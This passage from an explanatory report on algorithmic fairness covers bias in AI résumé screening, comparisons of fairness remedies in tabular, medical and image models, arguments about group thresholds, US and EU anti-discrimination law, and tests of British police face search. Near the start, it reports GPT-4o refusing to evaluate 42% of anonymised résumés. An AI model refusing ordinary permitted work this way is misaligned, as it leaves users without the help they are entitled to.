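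They also ran the résumés through a filter that replaces names with a placeholder. The filter caught every name, which made the male and female versions of each résumé identical, so the gap necessarily disappeared. This confirms that names caused the gap in this experiment, but removing them may not be enough in practice, because real *rirekisho* include a photograph and real men and women write different résumés.

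The filter also unexpectedly led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the résumés that had a placeholder instead of a name, apparently because the model's safety system reacted to the missing name. The other models still scored the two résumés differently in about 17% of the identical pairs.

### Why studies disagree about who benefits

Some studies find that hiring models favour White men, as many people expect. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which compare texts in the same way as CLIP in the dialect study. For each job description, they ranked more than 500 résumés by similarity and selected the top 10%. The models significantly favoured White names over Black names in 85.1% of the tests, and Black names over White names in 8.6%. They favoured male names in 51.9% and female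 names in 11.1%. In every comparison between Black men and White men, they favoured the White men's names.

The race result depends heavily on the choice of names. Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, to match the relative sizes of the two populations. When they used equally common names instead, Black names did better in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%. The original result may still describe what happens to real applicants, since Black applicants often have rarer names, but it is weaker evidence that these models respond to race itself.

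The table compares this study with others that tested the direction of bias.

| Study | Models | Task | Race favoured | Gender favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three embedding models | Rank résumés by similarity to a job description | White, or Black with equally common names | Mostly men |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | Yes or no to a phone screen | White | Men |
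| Gao and colleagues | 13 later models | Yes or no to a phone screen | Black or neither | Women or neither |
| Nguyen and Tan | Gemma 2B | Yes or no to a job or university place | White and Asian | Not reported |
| Karvonen and Marks | Chat models of 2024 and 2025 | Yes or no to an interview | Black | Women |
| Keita and colleagues | Five mostly older models | Estimate a salary | Varies by model | Men |
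| Bone and colleagues | Ten models of 2025 or later | Pick one of two applicants | Mostly Black | Mostly women |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Five chat models | Score from 1 to 10 | Not tested | Women |

A model's release date explains some of this. In the callback tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, GPT-4o-mini from 2024 favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026 had no significant gap for race or gender. But the study includes only one model from 2023, and Gemma 2B, from 2024, still favoured White applicants. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also from 2026, favoured women in the Japanese study.

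Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training first pushed models past neutrality and later brought them back towards it. Bone and colleagues tested the first part of this idea by comparing ten models before and after post-training. On average, post-training moved decisions 1.1 to 1.5 points towards Black and female applicants. Nearly all of the shift on race came from two models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4. Gemma 3 went from favouring White applicants by 7.1 points to a gap of 0.2, and Granite 4 went from favouring them by 6.5 points to favouring Black applicants by 1.0. Post-training can therefore remove or reverse a preference, but it doesn't explain why most of these models lean the way they do.

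Bias also depends on the task. Gerszberg and colleagues found that models that favour women when deciding whom to interview may still offer them less pay with the same résumés. The salary study by Keita and colleagues also tested whether giving the model a fairer role would help. One prompt cast the model as an ordinary recruiter under time pressure, and the other as a senior expert with fairness training and a standardised method. The expert role widened the gap in men's favour in some models and narrowed it in others.

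The same model can look fair in one study and biased in another. Gemma 3 27B showed almost no race gap when Bone's team had it compare two short profiles, but it favoured Black candidates when Karvonen and Marks gave it full résumés and a description of Meta. Results can also depend on the combination of race and gender. Keita and colleagues cite a study by An, Huang and colleagues (2025) in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher marks to women but lower marks to Black men. A test that averages results for men and women could miss such a penalty.

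A small gap does more harm when many employers use models with the same preference, because an applicant can't escape it by applying elsewhere. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as shut out if at least nine of their ten models would usually pick the competitor. Post-training raised the share of applicants shut out from 5.6% to 17.3%, mainly because the models agreed more about qualifications. The post-trained models shut out 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones.

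## Which remedy works best when methods are compared side by side?

The hiring studies are hard to compare because each used its own models, résumés and prompts. Tests of remedies often have the same problem. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) refer to hundreds of papers that claim to improve on group thresholds. They argue that the earlier comparisons were unreliable because researchers often compared remedies that left gaps of different sizes or started from different base models.

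### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a lender's ordinary model correctly classifies 80% of applicants and has a 20-point gap in true positive rate between two groups. A new training method gives 78% accuracy and a 5-point gap, while setting a separate threshold for each group gives 77% accuracy and no gap. Because one remedy is more accurate and the other more equal, the lender can't tell which is better until it adjusts the thresholds to leave a 5-point gap too. If their accuracy is then 79%, the thresholds are the better remedy.

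A remedy can look better than another because it was tested with a better base model. If the new method used a more flexible model, that model might have been more accurate even without the remedy. Both remedies should therefore use the same data and start from equally good models.

Unequal tuning can also skew a comparison. Developers choose many of a model's settings by trial and error, and a researcher who tries 50 settings for a new remedy but only one for the ordinary model gives the remedy 50 chances to do well. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) found that two routine settings, the optimiser (the procedure that updates the model's weights) and the learning rate (the size of each update), affected both accuracy and disparity in image models.

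### A test with 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt used five prediction tasks from a US census survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million people in each. The tasks included predicting income, employment and public health insurance coverage. They compared four racial groups, then repeated the experiment with only the two largest. A smaller medical survey brought the total to eleven experiments.

Each experiment included 1,000 models, made by training each of 20 methods 50 times with different settings. Four of the methods were ordinary, such as logistic regression and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The other 16 paired an ordinary method with one of five fairness methods. Two of the fairness methods alter the data before training, and the other three constrain the training itself.

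The comparison had four steps:

1. "Unprocess" every model. This means keeping its scores but choosing new group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, whatever the gap.
2. Pick the model with the highest accuracy after this step.
3. Set new group thresholds on that model's scores to allow a gap of 0 points, 1 point, 2 points and so on.
4. Compare these versions with all 1,000 original models on people whom none of the models had seen.

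Unprocessing makes the comparison fair because it separates the quality of a model's scores from how the model turns them into decisions. In the lending example, the ordinary model reaches 80% accuracy. If the new method's model reaches 82% after unprocessing, its scores are better, and the lender should set thresholds on those scores instead. If it reaches only 79%, the ordinary model has the better scores.

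The gap was the largest difference between any two groups in either true positive rate or false positive rate. At every gap size and on every dataset, the most accurate model with thresholds applied matched or beat every other model, within the margin of error.

In three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate scores still came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may explain such gains, since one of the constrained methods took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting. A developer can therefore include fairness methods in the search for the best scores and then use thresholds to set the gap between groups.

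The census experiments also help explain why constrained training had so little advantage. On the income task, unprocessing gave the constrained models about the same accuracy and disparity as the ordinary ones. The constraint had mostly moved the cutoff between "yes" and "no", which a developer can do more easily after training. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that adjusting thresholds is a close to optimal way to equalize error rates when the scores are close to the best possible. Other researchers have since constructed exceptions, but none appeared among the 11,000 models.

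Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data, in which each person is a row of recorded facts, so their result may not apply to images or text. They also measured only gaps in error rates, and another remedy might do better at equalising selection rates or calibration. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) also uses thresholds to equalise error rates, but treats this as a first step, because the share of "yes" decisions that are correct can still differ between groups. On two of Cruz and Hardt's five census tasks, there was almost nothing for a remedy to fix, because the most accurate model had a gap of less than 1 point when the data included only Black and White people.

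### Three remedies in opioid treatment

Wang and colleagues compared reweighing, constrained training and group thresholds on 366,825 opioid treatment episodes. The models predicted whether a patient would leave treatment early and whether they would stay more than 180 days. The table gives the results for gradient boosting, the best of the four model types. The gap is the difference in false positive rate between Black and White patients.

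| Remedy | Leaving early: gap | Leaving early: accuracy | Staying 180 days: gap | Staying 180 days: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 points | 62.6% | 15.0 points | 65.9% |
| Reweighing | 3.2 | 62.5% | 5.0 | 65.8% |
| Constrained training | 4.5 | 63.4% | 0.8 | 65.7% |
| Group thresholds | 1.4 | 62.4% | 0.5 | 62.6% |

Thresholds left the smallest gap for both outcomes, but they lowered accuracy on the second by 3.2 points. That is a large loss here, because a model that predicted nobody would stay would be right 61.4% of the time.

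Most of this loss probably came from the choice of thresholds, not the method itself. Without a remedy, the model wrongly predicted a long stay for 12% of the White patients who left sooner and 27% of the Black patients who did. Constrained training brought both figures to about 14%, while the thresholds brought both to about 38%. The thresholds also raised the true positive rate to about 63% in both groups, from 29% for White patients and 53% for Black patients. The software seems to have been maximising something other than overall accuracy, such as the average of its accuracy on patients who stayed long and its accuracy on patients who left sooner. Higher thresholds on the same scores could probably have equalised the groups with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

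Threshold adjustment worked worst on the neural network, where it left the racial gap in false positives for long stays essentially unchanged. Wang and colleagues report that the gap widened to 14.87 points, but it started at about 14.1, and the rates varied by several points from run to run. They suggest that the network's scores clustered near 0 and 1, where moving a threshold has little effect.

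The network's reported figures are also inconsistent. Its error rates after the adjustment imply an accuracy of about 65.3%, but the reported accuracy is 61.9%. The same calculation matches the reported accuracy for the unadjusted network and for another model with adjusted thresholds, so at least one of the adjusted network's figures is probably wrong. Its result is therefore weak evidence against adjusting thresholds.

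Wang and colleagues also tried leaving race out of the inputs. For early departures, this cut gradient boosting's gap from 26.8 points to 15.6 and hardly changed how well the model ranked patients. All three remedies did much better, presumably because features such as region and employment still acted as proxies for race after it was removed.

### Prompts against conventional remedies

A developer can also give each person's record to a language model as text and ask for a prediction. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of making such predictions fairer with eight conventional remedies. Most of the prompts contained 16 solved examples from the training data, and the methods differed mainly in how they chose these examples. For instance, one took half from each group, and another changed some of the answers to favour the disadvantaged group.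 The study applied the conventional remedies to four ordinary types of model and used GPT-4o-mini as the language model.

The table gives the average accuracy and the average gap in true positive rate for each set of eight methods.

| Prediction and groups | Conventional: accuracy | Conventional: gap | Prompts: accuracy | Prompts: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 83% | 9.3 points | 78% | 10.3 points |
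| Income, by race | 84% | 6.3 | 79% | 7.0 |
| Reoffending, by sex | 64% | 9.2 | 61% | 13.1 |
| Reoffending, by race | 64% | 9.5 | 59% | 49.1 |
| Credit default, by sex | 81% | 0.7 | 67% | 4.6 |
| Credit default, by age | 81% | 2.0 | 68% | 7.3 |

The conventional methods did better than the prompts in every row of the comparison. Li and colleagues report an average gap of 6.2 points with the conventional methods and 15.2 with the prompts, a reduction of 59.6%. Much of that difference comes from one row, the gap by race in predicting reoffending. Without that row, the averages are 5.5 and 8.5 points. GPT-4o-mini had a gap of 78 points on that task when it received no examples, so the prompt methods had a great deal to correct.

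Stronger language models didn't change the overall result. Li and colleagues repeated the income tasks with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, and the conventional methods were significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. More capable models have come out since, so the size of the difference may have changed.

Earlier studies reported better results for prompts, partly because they used test sets with equal numbers of people from each group and with each outcome. This removes differences in base rates, which makes selection rates look more equal. When the prompt methods were used to predict income, the average gap in selection rate between men and women was 7.4 points on a balanced test set and 16.2 on a random one. The gap in true positive rate, which doesn't depend directly on base rates, was about 9 points on both.

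The remedies in this comparison were applied to different base models, which also had different amounts of data. The conventional models learned from the whole training set, while the language model saw only 16 examples. Li and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned two small language models, continuing their training on all the available records. This greatly narrowed the difference between the language models and the conventional ones. One fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini predicted income with 86.7% accuracy and a gap of 1.6 points between the sexes, better on both counts than any of the conventional averages. Across all the tabular prediction tasks, however, the fine-tuned models had no significant advantage over conventional methods on any measure of disparity, and each fine-tuning run cost about $8 and took about an hour.

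### Images

The case for changing how a model is trained is stronger with images. *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*, a Harvard Medical School article by Caruso, describes tests of four models that diagnose cancer from tissue slides. Across 20 types of cancer, the models did worse for some groups in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. For example, they had trouble distinguishing subtypes of lung cancer in African American patients and in men.

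The researchers then applied FAIR-Path, which uses contrastive learning to train a model to emphasise the differences between cancers and play down those between demographic groups. It reduced the disparities by about 88%. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* puts the reduction at "up to 88.5%", which would make 88% close to the best result rather than the typical one.

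A reduction relative to the original models doesn't show that FAIR-Path works better than other remedies or more careful ordinary training. Tan, Hu and Zhang designed their benchmark, NH-Fair, to compare remedies with more careful ordinary training. It covers about a dozen remedies and seven image datasets, ranging from celebrity photographs to skin lesions.

They first trained many ordinary models with different settings and noted the best accuracy any of them reached for each group. Suppose the best figures were 92% for men and 88% for women, in different models. The baseline would be the single model that came closest to both figures. They then looked for versions of each remedy that were more accurate than this baseline for both groups, and chose the one with the smallest gap between the groups. If there were none, they accepted a version that was more accurate for the worse-served group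 but less accurate for the other.

Most fairness methods did not significantly outperform the baseline once accuracy was taken into account. Data augmentation outperformed it most consistently. This method trains the model on altered copies of the images, for instance with changed colours or angles, and it narrowed gaps without lowering accuracy. *Drop the shortcuts*, a study of medical images, also found that augmentation improved fairness and made race and other traits harder for a model to detect.

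Tan, Hu and Zhang accounted for fairness in the NH-Fair baseline by using each group's accuracy to select it. Their result therefore supports choosing carefully among ordinary models, which requires knowing the group membership of at least some people.

Better general-purpose models can also help. Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models* (2024) reports that large models with a richer representation of tissue partly reduced the disparities between groups. But in NH-Fair, large models that handle both images and text still had gaps between groups despite higher average accuracy, and larger versions were not reliably fairer.

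### How much accuracy the remedies cost

The individual results from Li and colleagues illustrate the range of trade-offs. Each figure below is an average over four types of model, and the gap is again the difference in true positive rate.

| Remedy | Income, by sex: gap | Income: accuracy | Reoffending, by race: gap | Reoffending: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 points | 84.9% | 23.6 points | 64.6% |
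| Correlation tuning (adjusts the training data) | 2.8 | 84.5% | 5.8 | 64.3% |
| Adversarial training | 21.8 | 84.1% | 11.3 | 65.3% |
| Equalising error rates after training | 3.7 | 82.6% | 2.2 | 60.5% |
| Changing only uncertain decisions | 15.7 | 77.6% | 4.1 | 63.8% |

Correlation tuning closed most of both gaps and reduced accuracy by less than half a point. Equalising error rates after training reduced accuracy by 2.3 and 4.1 points. This seems to contradict Cruz and Hardt, but the two remedies left gaps of different sizes. On reoffending, equalising error rates left a gap of 2.2 points and correlation tuning left 5.8. A fair test would require loosening the equalisation until it also left a gap of 5.8 points.

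Closing the last few points of the gap between groups can reduce accuracy especially sharply, because exact equality may require the random decisions described earlier. In one example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing a 5-point gap made random decisions unnecessary. The reoffending data also cover only 6,172 people, so scores trained on them may be further from the best possible than scores trained on a million census records.

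The choice of measure can reverse the ranking. Adversarial training more than doubled the gap in true positive rate between men and women on the income task, but it cut the gap in selection rate from 18.1 points to 4.8. Whether it succeeded therefore depends on whether the developer cares more about who gets a "yes" or about who is wrongly refused.

For tabular data, the best evidence favours training the most accurate model available and then setting a separate threshold for each group, if the aim is equal error rates and the system may use group membership when it decides. If the system may not use it then, reweighing is a reasonable alternative, since it needs group membership only during training. When Wang and colleagues used reweighing to narrow racial gaps in the opioid study, accuracy fell by at most half a point. For images, a developer should start with careful tuning and data augmentation,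 and add a specialised method such as FAIR-Path only if it does better than both.

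## Should a system treat groups differently to make results more equal?

Using a separate threshold for each group equalises error rates well on tabular data, but it means treating people with the same score differently. Some researchers think this is unfair to the people who face the higher threshold, while others think a single threshold is unfair to the group that gets more wrong decisions. Experiments alone can't settle the dispute because it is partly about values. In American hiring, the law has already settled part of it.

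### One rule for everyone

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) defends a simple procedure. The decision-maker estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible, picks the highest acceptable risk, and applies that limit to everyone. Two people with the same risk then get the same decision, whatever their group.

This rule usually leaves error rates unequal, because the distribution of risk differs between groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that forcing the rates to match can hurt people in every group. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives an example from diabetes screening. If each patient gets the decision that suits their own risk, screening misses less than 0.1% of the Asian patients who have diabetes, and a larger share of the White patients who do. Setting the risk threshold for screening at 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian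 patients would bring both miss rates to 0.7%. But the clinic would then screen a White patient with a 1% risk and turn away an Asian patient with a 2% risk.

A system can apply one rule to everyone and still take group membership into account. Women are typically less likely than men with similar criminal histories to commit a violent crime in future, so a risk score that leaves out sex tends to overstate women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Wisconsin adopted sex-specific tools for this reason. They also warn that calibration is a weak safeguard. A bank could score applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring their income and credit history. Its scores could be calibrated for every racial group, and the bank could still reject reliable borrowers from high-risk neighbourhoods.

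The main reply is that the risk estimates are often less accurate for one group. With a single threshold, the lender can then refuse more of that group's reliable applicants, as happened with group D in the earlier lending example. Those applicants lose out on loans because the lender lacks better information.

### Equal error rates

Defenders of equal error rates focus on the people harmed by mistakes. *With Malice Towards None* (2019) uses the example of parole, arguing that freedom is a fundamental right nobody should lose needlessly, so a prisoner who would not reoffend should have the same chance of release whatever their group. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) argues more generally that because mistakes have consequences for people, a system should make them equally often in every group.

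*Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) adds that people's behavior depends partly on how they expect a system to treat them. In the first lending example, becoming able to repay raises a group A member's chance of approval from 20% to 90%, a gain of 70 percentage points. For a group B member, the chance rises from 10% to 70%, a gain of 60 points. Group B's members gain less from the same effort, so fewer of them may make that effort, and the difference in base rates could grow. The argument is weaker where people have little control over the outcome, as with many diseases.

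*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) objects that this view overlooks individuals. If unequal false positive rates were unfair in themselves, a court would always have some reason to set a higher threshold for the group with the higher base rate. A defendant from that group could then go free while someone from another group, with the same risk, stayed in jail. Their different treatment would depend on how often other members of their groups reoffend.

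The dispute over COMPAS was a clash of this kind. According to *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), the two sides argued about measures but were using different theories of fairness.

### Raising the worst-served group

A developer can equalise error rates by making the system worse for the group it serves best. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell call this levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). The lender in the earlier example did this by approving group C's applicants partly at random.

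Mittelstadt and his co-authors blame "strict egalitarianism by default", the habit of treating a smaller gap as fairer even if no one benefits. They propose starting from the harm people suffer. In hiring and lending, for example, the harm may be that too few people in a group are hired or approved for loans, and the direct remedy is to select more of them. In medicine, missed cases and false alarms both do harm, so the remedy is to reduce both.

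A developer can put this into practice by setting a minimum standard instead of a maximum gap. Suppose the lender requires a true positive rate of at least 85% in every group. Group A already meets the standard at 90%. The lender would have to raise group B's rate from 70%, and refusing more of group A's repayers wouldn't help it meet the standard.

Making results more equal is easy to accept when better data helps one group without hurting anyone else, but much harder when places are limited. In the hospital programme that Obermeyer's team studied, choosing patients by illness instead of cost meant replacing some healthier White patients with sicker Black patients. A strict rule against making anyone worse off would have blocked that change and preserved an advantage that came from a faulty label.

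### Recognising relevant differences

Treating groups alike is sometimes a mistake. The US military draft applies only to men, so a language model that gives men and women the same answer about it is wrong. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness research has neglected such cases. A model that ignored group membership could get a perfect score on most of the earlier fairness tests they reviewed.

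One test has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, half of the questions call for treating two groups differently and half for treating them the same. Four sets ask about facts: religious populations, the make-up of occupations, American discrimination law, and grounds for asylum. In one legal question, a shop forbids all headwear, and the model must choose which item the shop may refuse to let a job applicant wear. The answer is a baseball cap rather than a hijab, because employers must make reasonable allowance for religious practice.

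The answers in the other four sets depend on values. The questions cover which assumptions or phrases do more harm, which groups deserve extra recruitment efforts, and who should avoid wearing another culture's dress. In one, the marked answer is that it's worse to assume a man in a wheelchair failed to understand a discussion than to assume this of a man with a new briefcase.

The test gives two scores. Difference awareness is the share of correct answers on the 1,000 questions that call for different treatment. Contextual awareness checks that the model doesn't see differences everywhere. It is

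A ÷ (A + W),

where A is the number of those correct answers and W is the number of times the model singled out a group when it should have treated both the same. A model that always picked the right group when a difference mattered, but also singled out a group in every other question, would score 1 for difference awareness and 0.5 for contextual awareness. Random guessing scores one third on both.

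Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two standard fairness tests but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

The researchers tested four fairness instructions, including the statement from Tamkin's study that using protected characteristics is illegal, on three of the larger models. The instructions lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, most of all on the questions about values. They also changed some factual answers. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would answer, when given a fairness instruction, that neither sex was. Prompts to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

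The factual questions are stronger evidence than the others, on which a model scores well by agreeing with the researchers, for instance that employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts. An opponent of affirmative action would mark that answer wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that users pick the question sets that match their own values. The legal set also contains only 66 distinct scenarios, each reworded about 15 times, and much of the test is specific to the United States.

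The main worry about this position is that someone has to decide which differences are relevant, and if they get it wrong, the result is ordinary discrimination. Wang and colleagues agree that treating groups differently in the wrong setting can make group differences look fixed and legitimate.

The models may be more capable than their scores suggest. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that they default to equal treatment because it is easier than working out which differences matter and what follows from them. Its method has the model identify the relevant differences first and then decide. Across ten models and four benchmarks, this did significantly better than asking for the decision in one step.

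### One clinic, four answers

A hypothetical clinic shows how the four positions differ. It serves two groups of 10,000 people and has accurate estimates of each person's risk of a disease. In group A, 2,000 people have an 8% risk and 4,000 have a 1% risk, so the clinic expects 160 + 40 = 200 cases. In group B, 2,250 people have an 8% risk and 2,000 have a 1% risk, so it expects 180 + 20 = 200 cases. Nobody else is at risk. The clinic has 4,250 screening appointments and later gets money for 2,000 more. The table gives the share of cases it finds.

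| Position | Group A, 4,250 appointments | Group B, 4,250 appointments | Group A, 6,250 appointments | Group B, 6,250 appointments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for everyone | 80% | 90% | 87% | 93% |
| Equal error rates | 81% | 81% | 90% | 90% |
| Raise the worst-served group | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Relevant differences (if a missed case does twice as much harm in group B) | 80% | 90% | 80% | 100% |

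With 4,250 appointments, the clinic can screen everyone at 8% risk and find 340 cases. To equalise the error rates, it would have to move about 220 appointments from high-risk people in group B to low-risk people in group A. It would then find two more cases in group A but miss 18 more in group B. This is almost pure levelling down, and only a strict defender of equal error rates would do it.

With the extra 2,000 appointments, the clinic finds 360 cases in total however it shares them out. Under one rule for everyone, it would hold a lottery among the 6,000 people with a 1% risk, two thirds of whom are in group A. Someone who wants equal error rates, or wants to raise the worst-served group, would give all the new appointments to group A. Someone looking for relevant differences would first ask what happens to people whose disease the clinic misses. If group B lives far from a hospital and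 suffers twice as much harm from a missed case, all the new appointments should go to group B, even though the gap between the groups would double.

People who hold these positions disagree much less if the estimates are wrong. Suppose doctors seldom tested group A in the past, and 1,000 of the people with a recorded risk of 1% really have a risk of 9%. Group A then has 280 cases, and the original 4,250 appointments detect only 57% of them, though the clinic's records still show 80%. People on every side have a reason to support correcting the estimates, because it puts the people at highest risk first, reveals the true error rates, helps the group with the worst service, and shows a difference that matters. They might still disagree about who should give up an appointment.

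Arrest records raise the same problem, because a single threshold passes on any bias in them. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crime instead of minor offences, since researchers believe arrests for violent crime are less prone to such bias.

### What American law allows

American employers can't legally use all of these remedies. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added a ban on group-based test scoring in 1991 (U.S. Code, 2011). Employers may not adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-offs, or otherwise alter the results on any of those grounds, according to the text of *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law.

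The provision's plain wording rules out both group thresholds and group recalibration for such tests, with no exception for an employer trying to close a gap. It doesn't stop an employer from moving the cut-off for everyone. Title VII doesn't define an employment-related test, so a court might have to decide whether an AI system's score for a résumé counts as one.

Title VII also restricts practices that treat everyone alike but have unequal results, which lawyers call disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion. The rule held back Black employees and had little to do with job performance. Congress wrote the principle into Title VII in 1991. A claimant has to show that a particular practice causes the disparity, and the employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent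 with business necessity. Even then, the claimant can win by identifying a suitable alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. An employer can therefore face a claim because its test screens out more Black applicants, but it is not allowed to solve the problem by lowering the cut-off for them.

Since 2025, the federal government has tried to end disparate-impact liability. An executive order of April 23, 2025, quoted by the National Association of Realtors, made it federal policy to eliminate the use of this liability "to the maximum degree possible" and required agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The White House argues in its *Fact Sheet* (2025) that such liability forces organisations to rebalance results by race and so violates the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment.

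On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. According to the Justice Department, an employer now only needs to show that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. The claimant has to prove that the practice directly caused the disparity and offer an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

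Former EEOC leaders disagree. In a response described by the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that the Supreme Court has long treated Title VII's two kinds of liability as compatible, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence that only one justice signed. The law firm AGG points out that the opinion leaves Title VII and court precedent unchanged, so workers can still bring private claims. An employer that stops checking its hiring system for gaps may satisfy the federal government but still lose in court. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing.

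In lending, a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule effective July 21, 2026, removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. States can still be stricter, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules of their own. A national lender therefore has reason to keep measuring gaps between groups.

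### What European law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data used to train and test high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers of these systems must also look for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. Article 10 doesn't require equal error rates or any other measure of fairness.

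A provider can't measure a racial gap without some information about race. EU data-protection law treats that information as sensitive, along with data on health, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The AI Act originally dealt with this conflict in Article 10(5), which van Bekkum (2024) examines in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) replaced that provision with a broader one, Article 4a.

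Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also secure the data, restrict access, keep it from other parties, record their reasons, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends. Organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems, may now do the same, but Article 4a doesn't require them to look for bias.

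The deletion rule affects the choice of remedy, because a provider that uses reweighing can delete the data after training, while one that uses group thresholds needs it for every new applicant. Permission to process the data doesn't settle whether EU discrimination law allows a company to treat two applicants differently.

The 2026 regulation postponed the duties in Article 10 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Article 4a is already in force, so companies may use sensitive data to check for bias more than a year before they are required to check for it.

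## Do remedies last once a system is in use?

A remedy can pass its tests and still fail once a system is in use. In 2024, British police chiefs set a threshold that greatly reduced the racial gap in their national face-search system, then abandoned it a month later because it produced fewer leads.

### Testing the police face search

British police use the system to identify unknown people in CCTV stills, phone footage and social media pictures. An officer submits a picture, and Cognitec's software compares it with about 19 million custody photographs, scores each comparison and lists the closest matches above a threshold. The Home Office, the ministry that provides the system, reports in its *Summary* (2025) of the test results that police run about 25,000 of these searches a month.

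The ministry had the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, test the software. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches with pictures of 401 volunteers, who came from acting agencies and the police cadets. The testers searched a reference set of about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men. Equal numbers matter because a group with more photographs in the reference set has more chances of a false match.

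With no threshold, the software ranked the correct person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches for people in the reference set. But it always finds a closest match, even when the person is not in the set, and a threshold is meant to filter out those wrong suggestions. In the table, the true positive rate is the share of searches for someone in the set that return that person. The false positive rate is the share of searches for someone not in the set that return anyone.

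| Group | True positive rate at 0.9 | True positive rate at 0.8 | False positive rate at 0.8 | False positive rate at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 96.9% | 99.2% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 99.6% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 99.4% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 98.9% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 92.1% | 98.6% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

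At a threshold of 0.8, the software found nearly everyone who was in the set, but the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the software missed Black men in 17% of searches and Asian men in 1%. Raising the threshold for everyone therefore removed the gap in false positives but opened one in missed matches. The worst-off group also changed, from Black women at 0.8 to Black men at 0.9.

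Some of these rates are imprecise. The test included only 60 Black women, and their false positive rate of 9.9% has a standard error of 2.6 points. White women had so few false positives that it is unclear whether the rate for Black women is 30 or 300 times as high. However, the difference between white people and the other two groups is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

A threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise in this test, but it may be wrong for the police. At that threshold, the true positive rate was at least 95% in every group, and the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and no more than 0.4% for any other group. However, the volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, while pictures from real investigations are often blurred or badly lit. The police database is also about 100 times as large as the test set, which gives many more chances of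 a false match.

### Who the police search for

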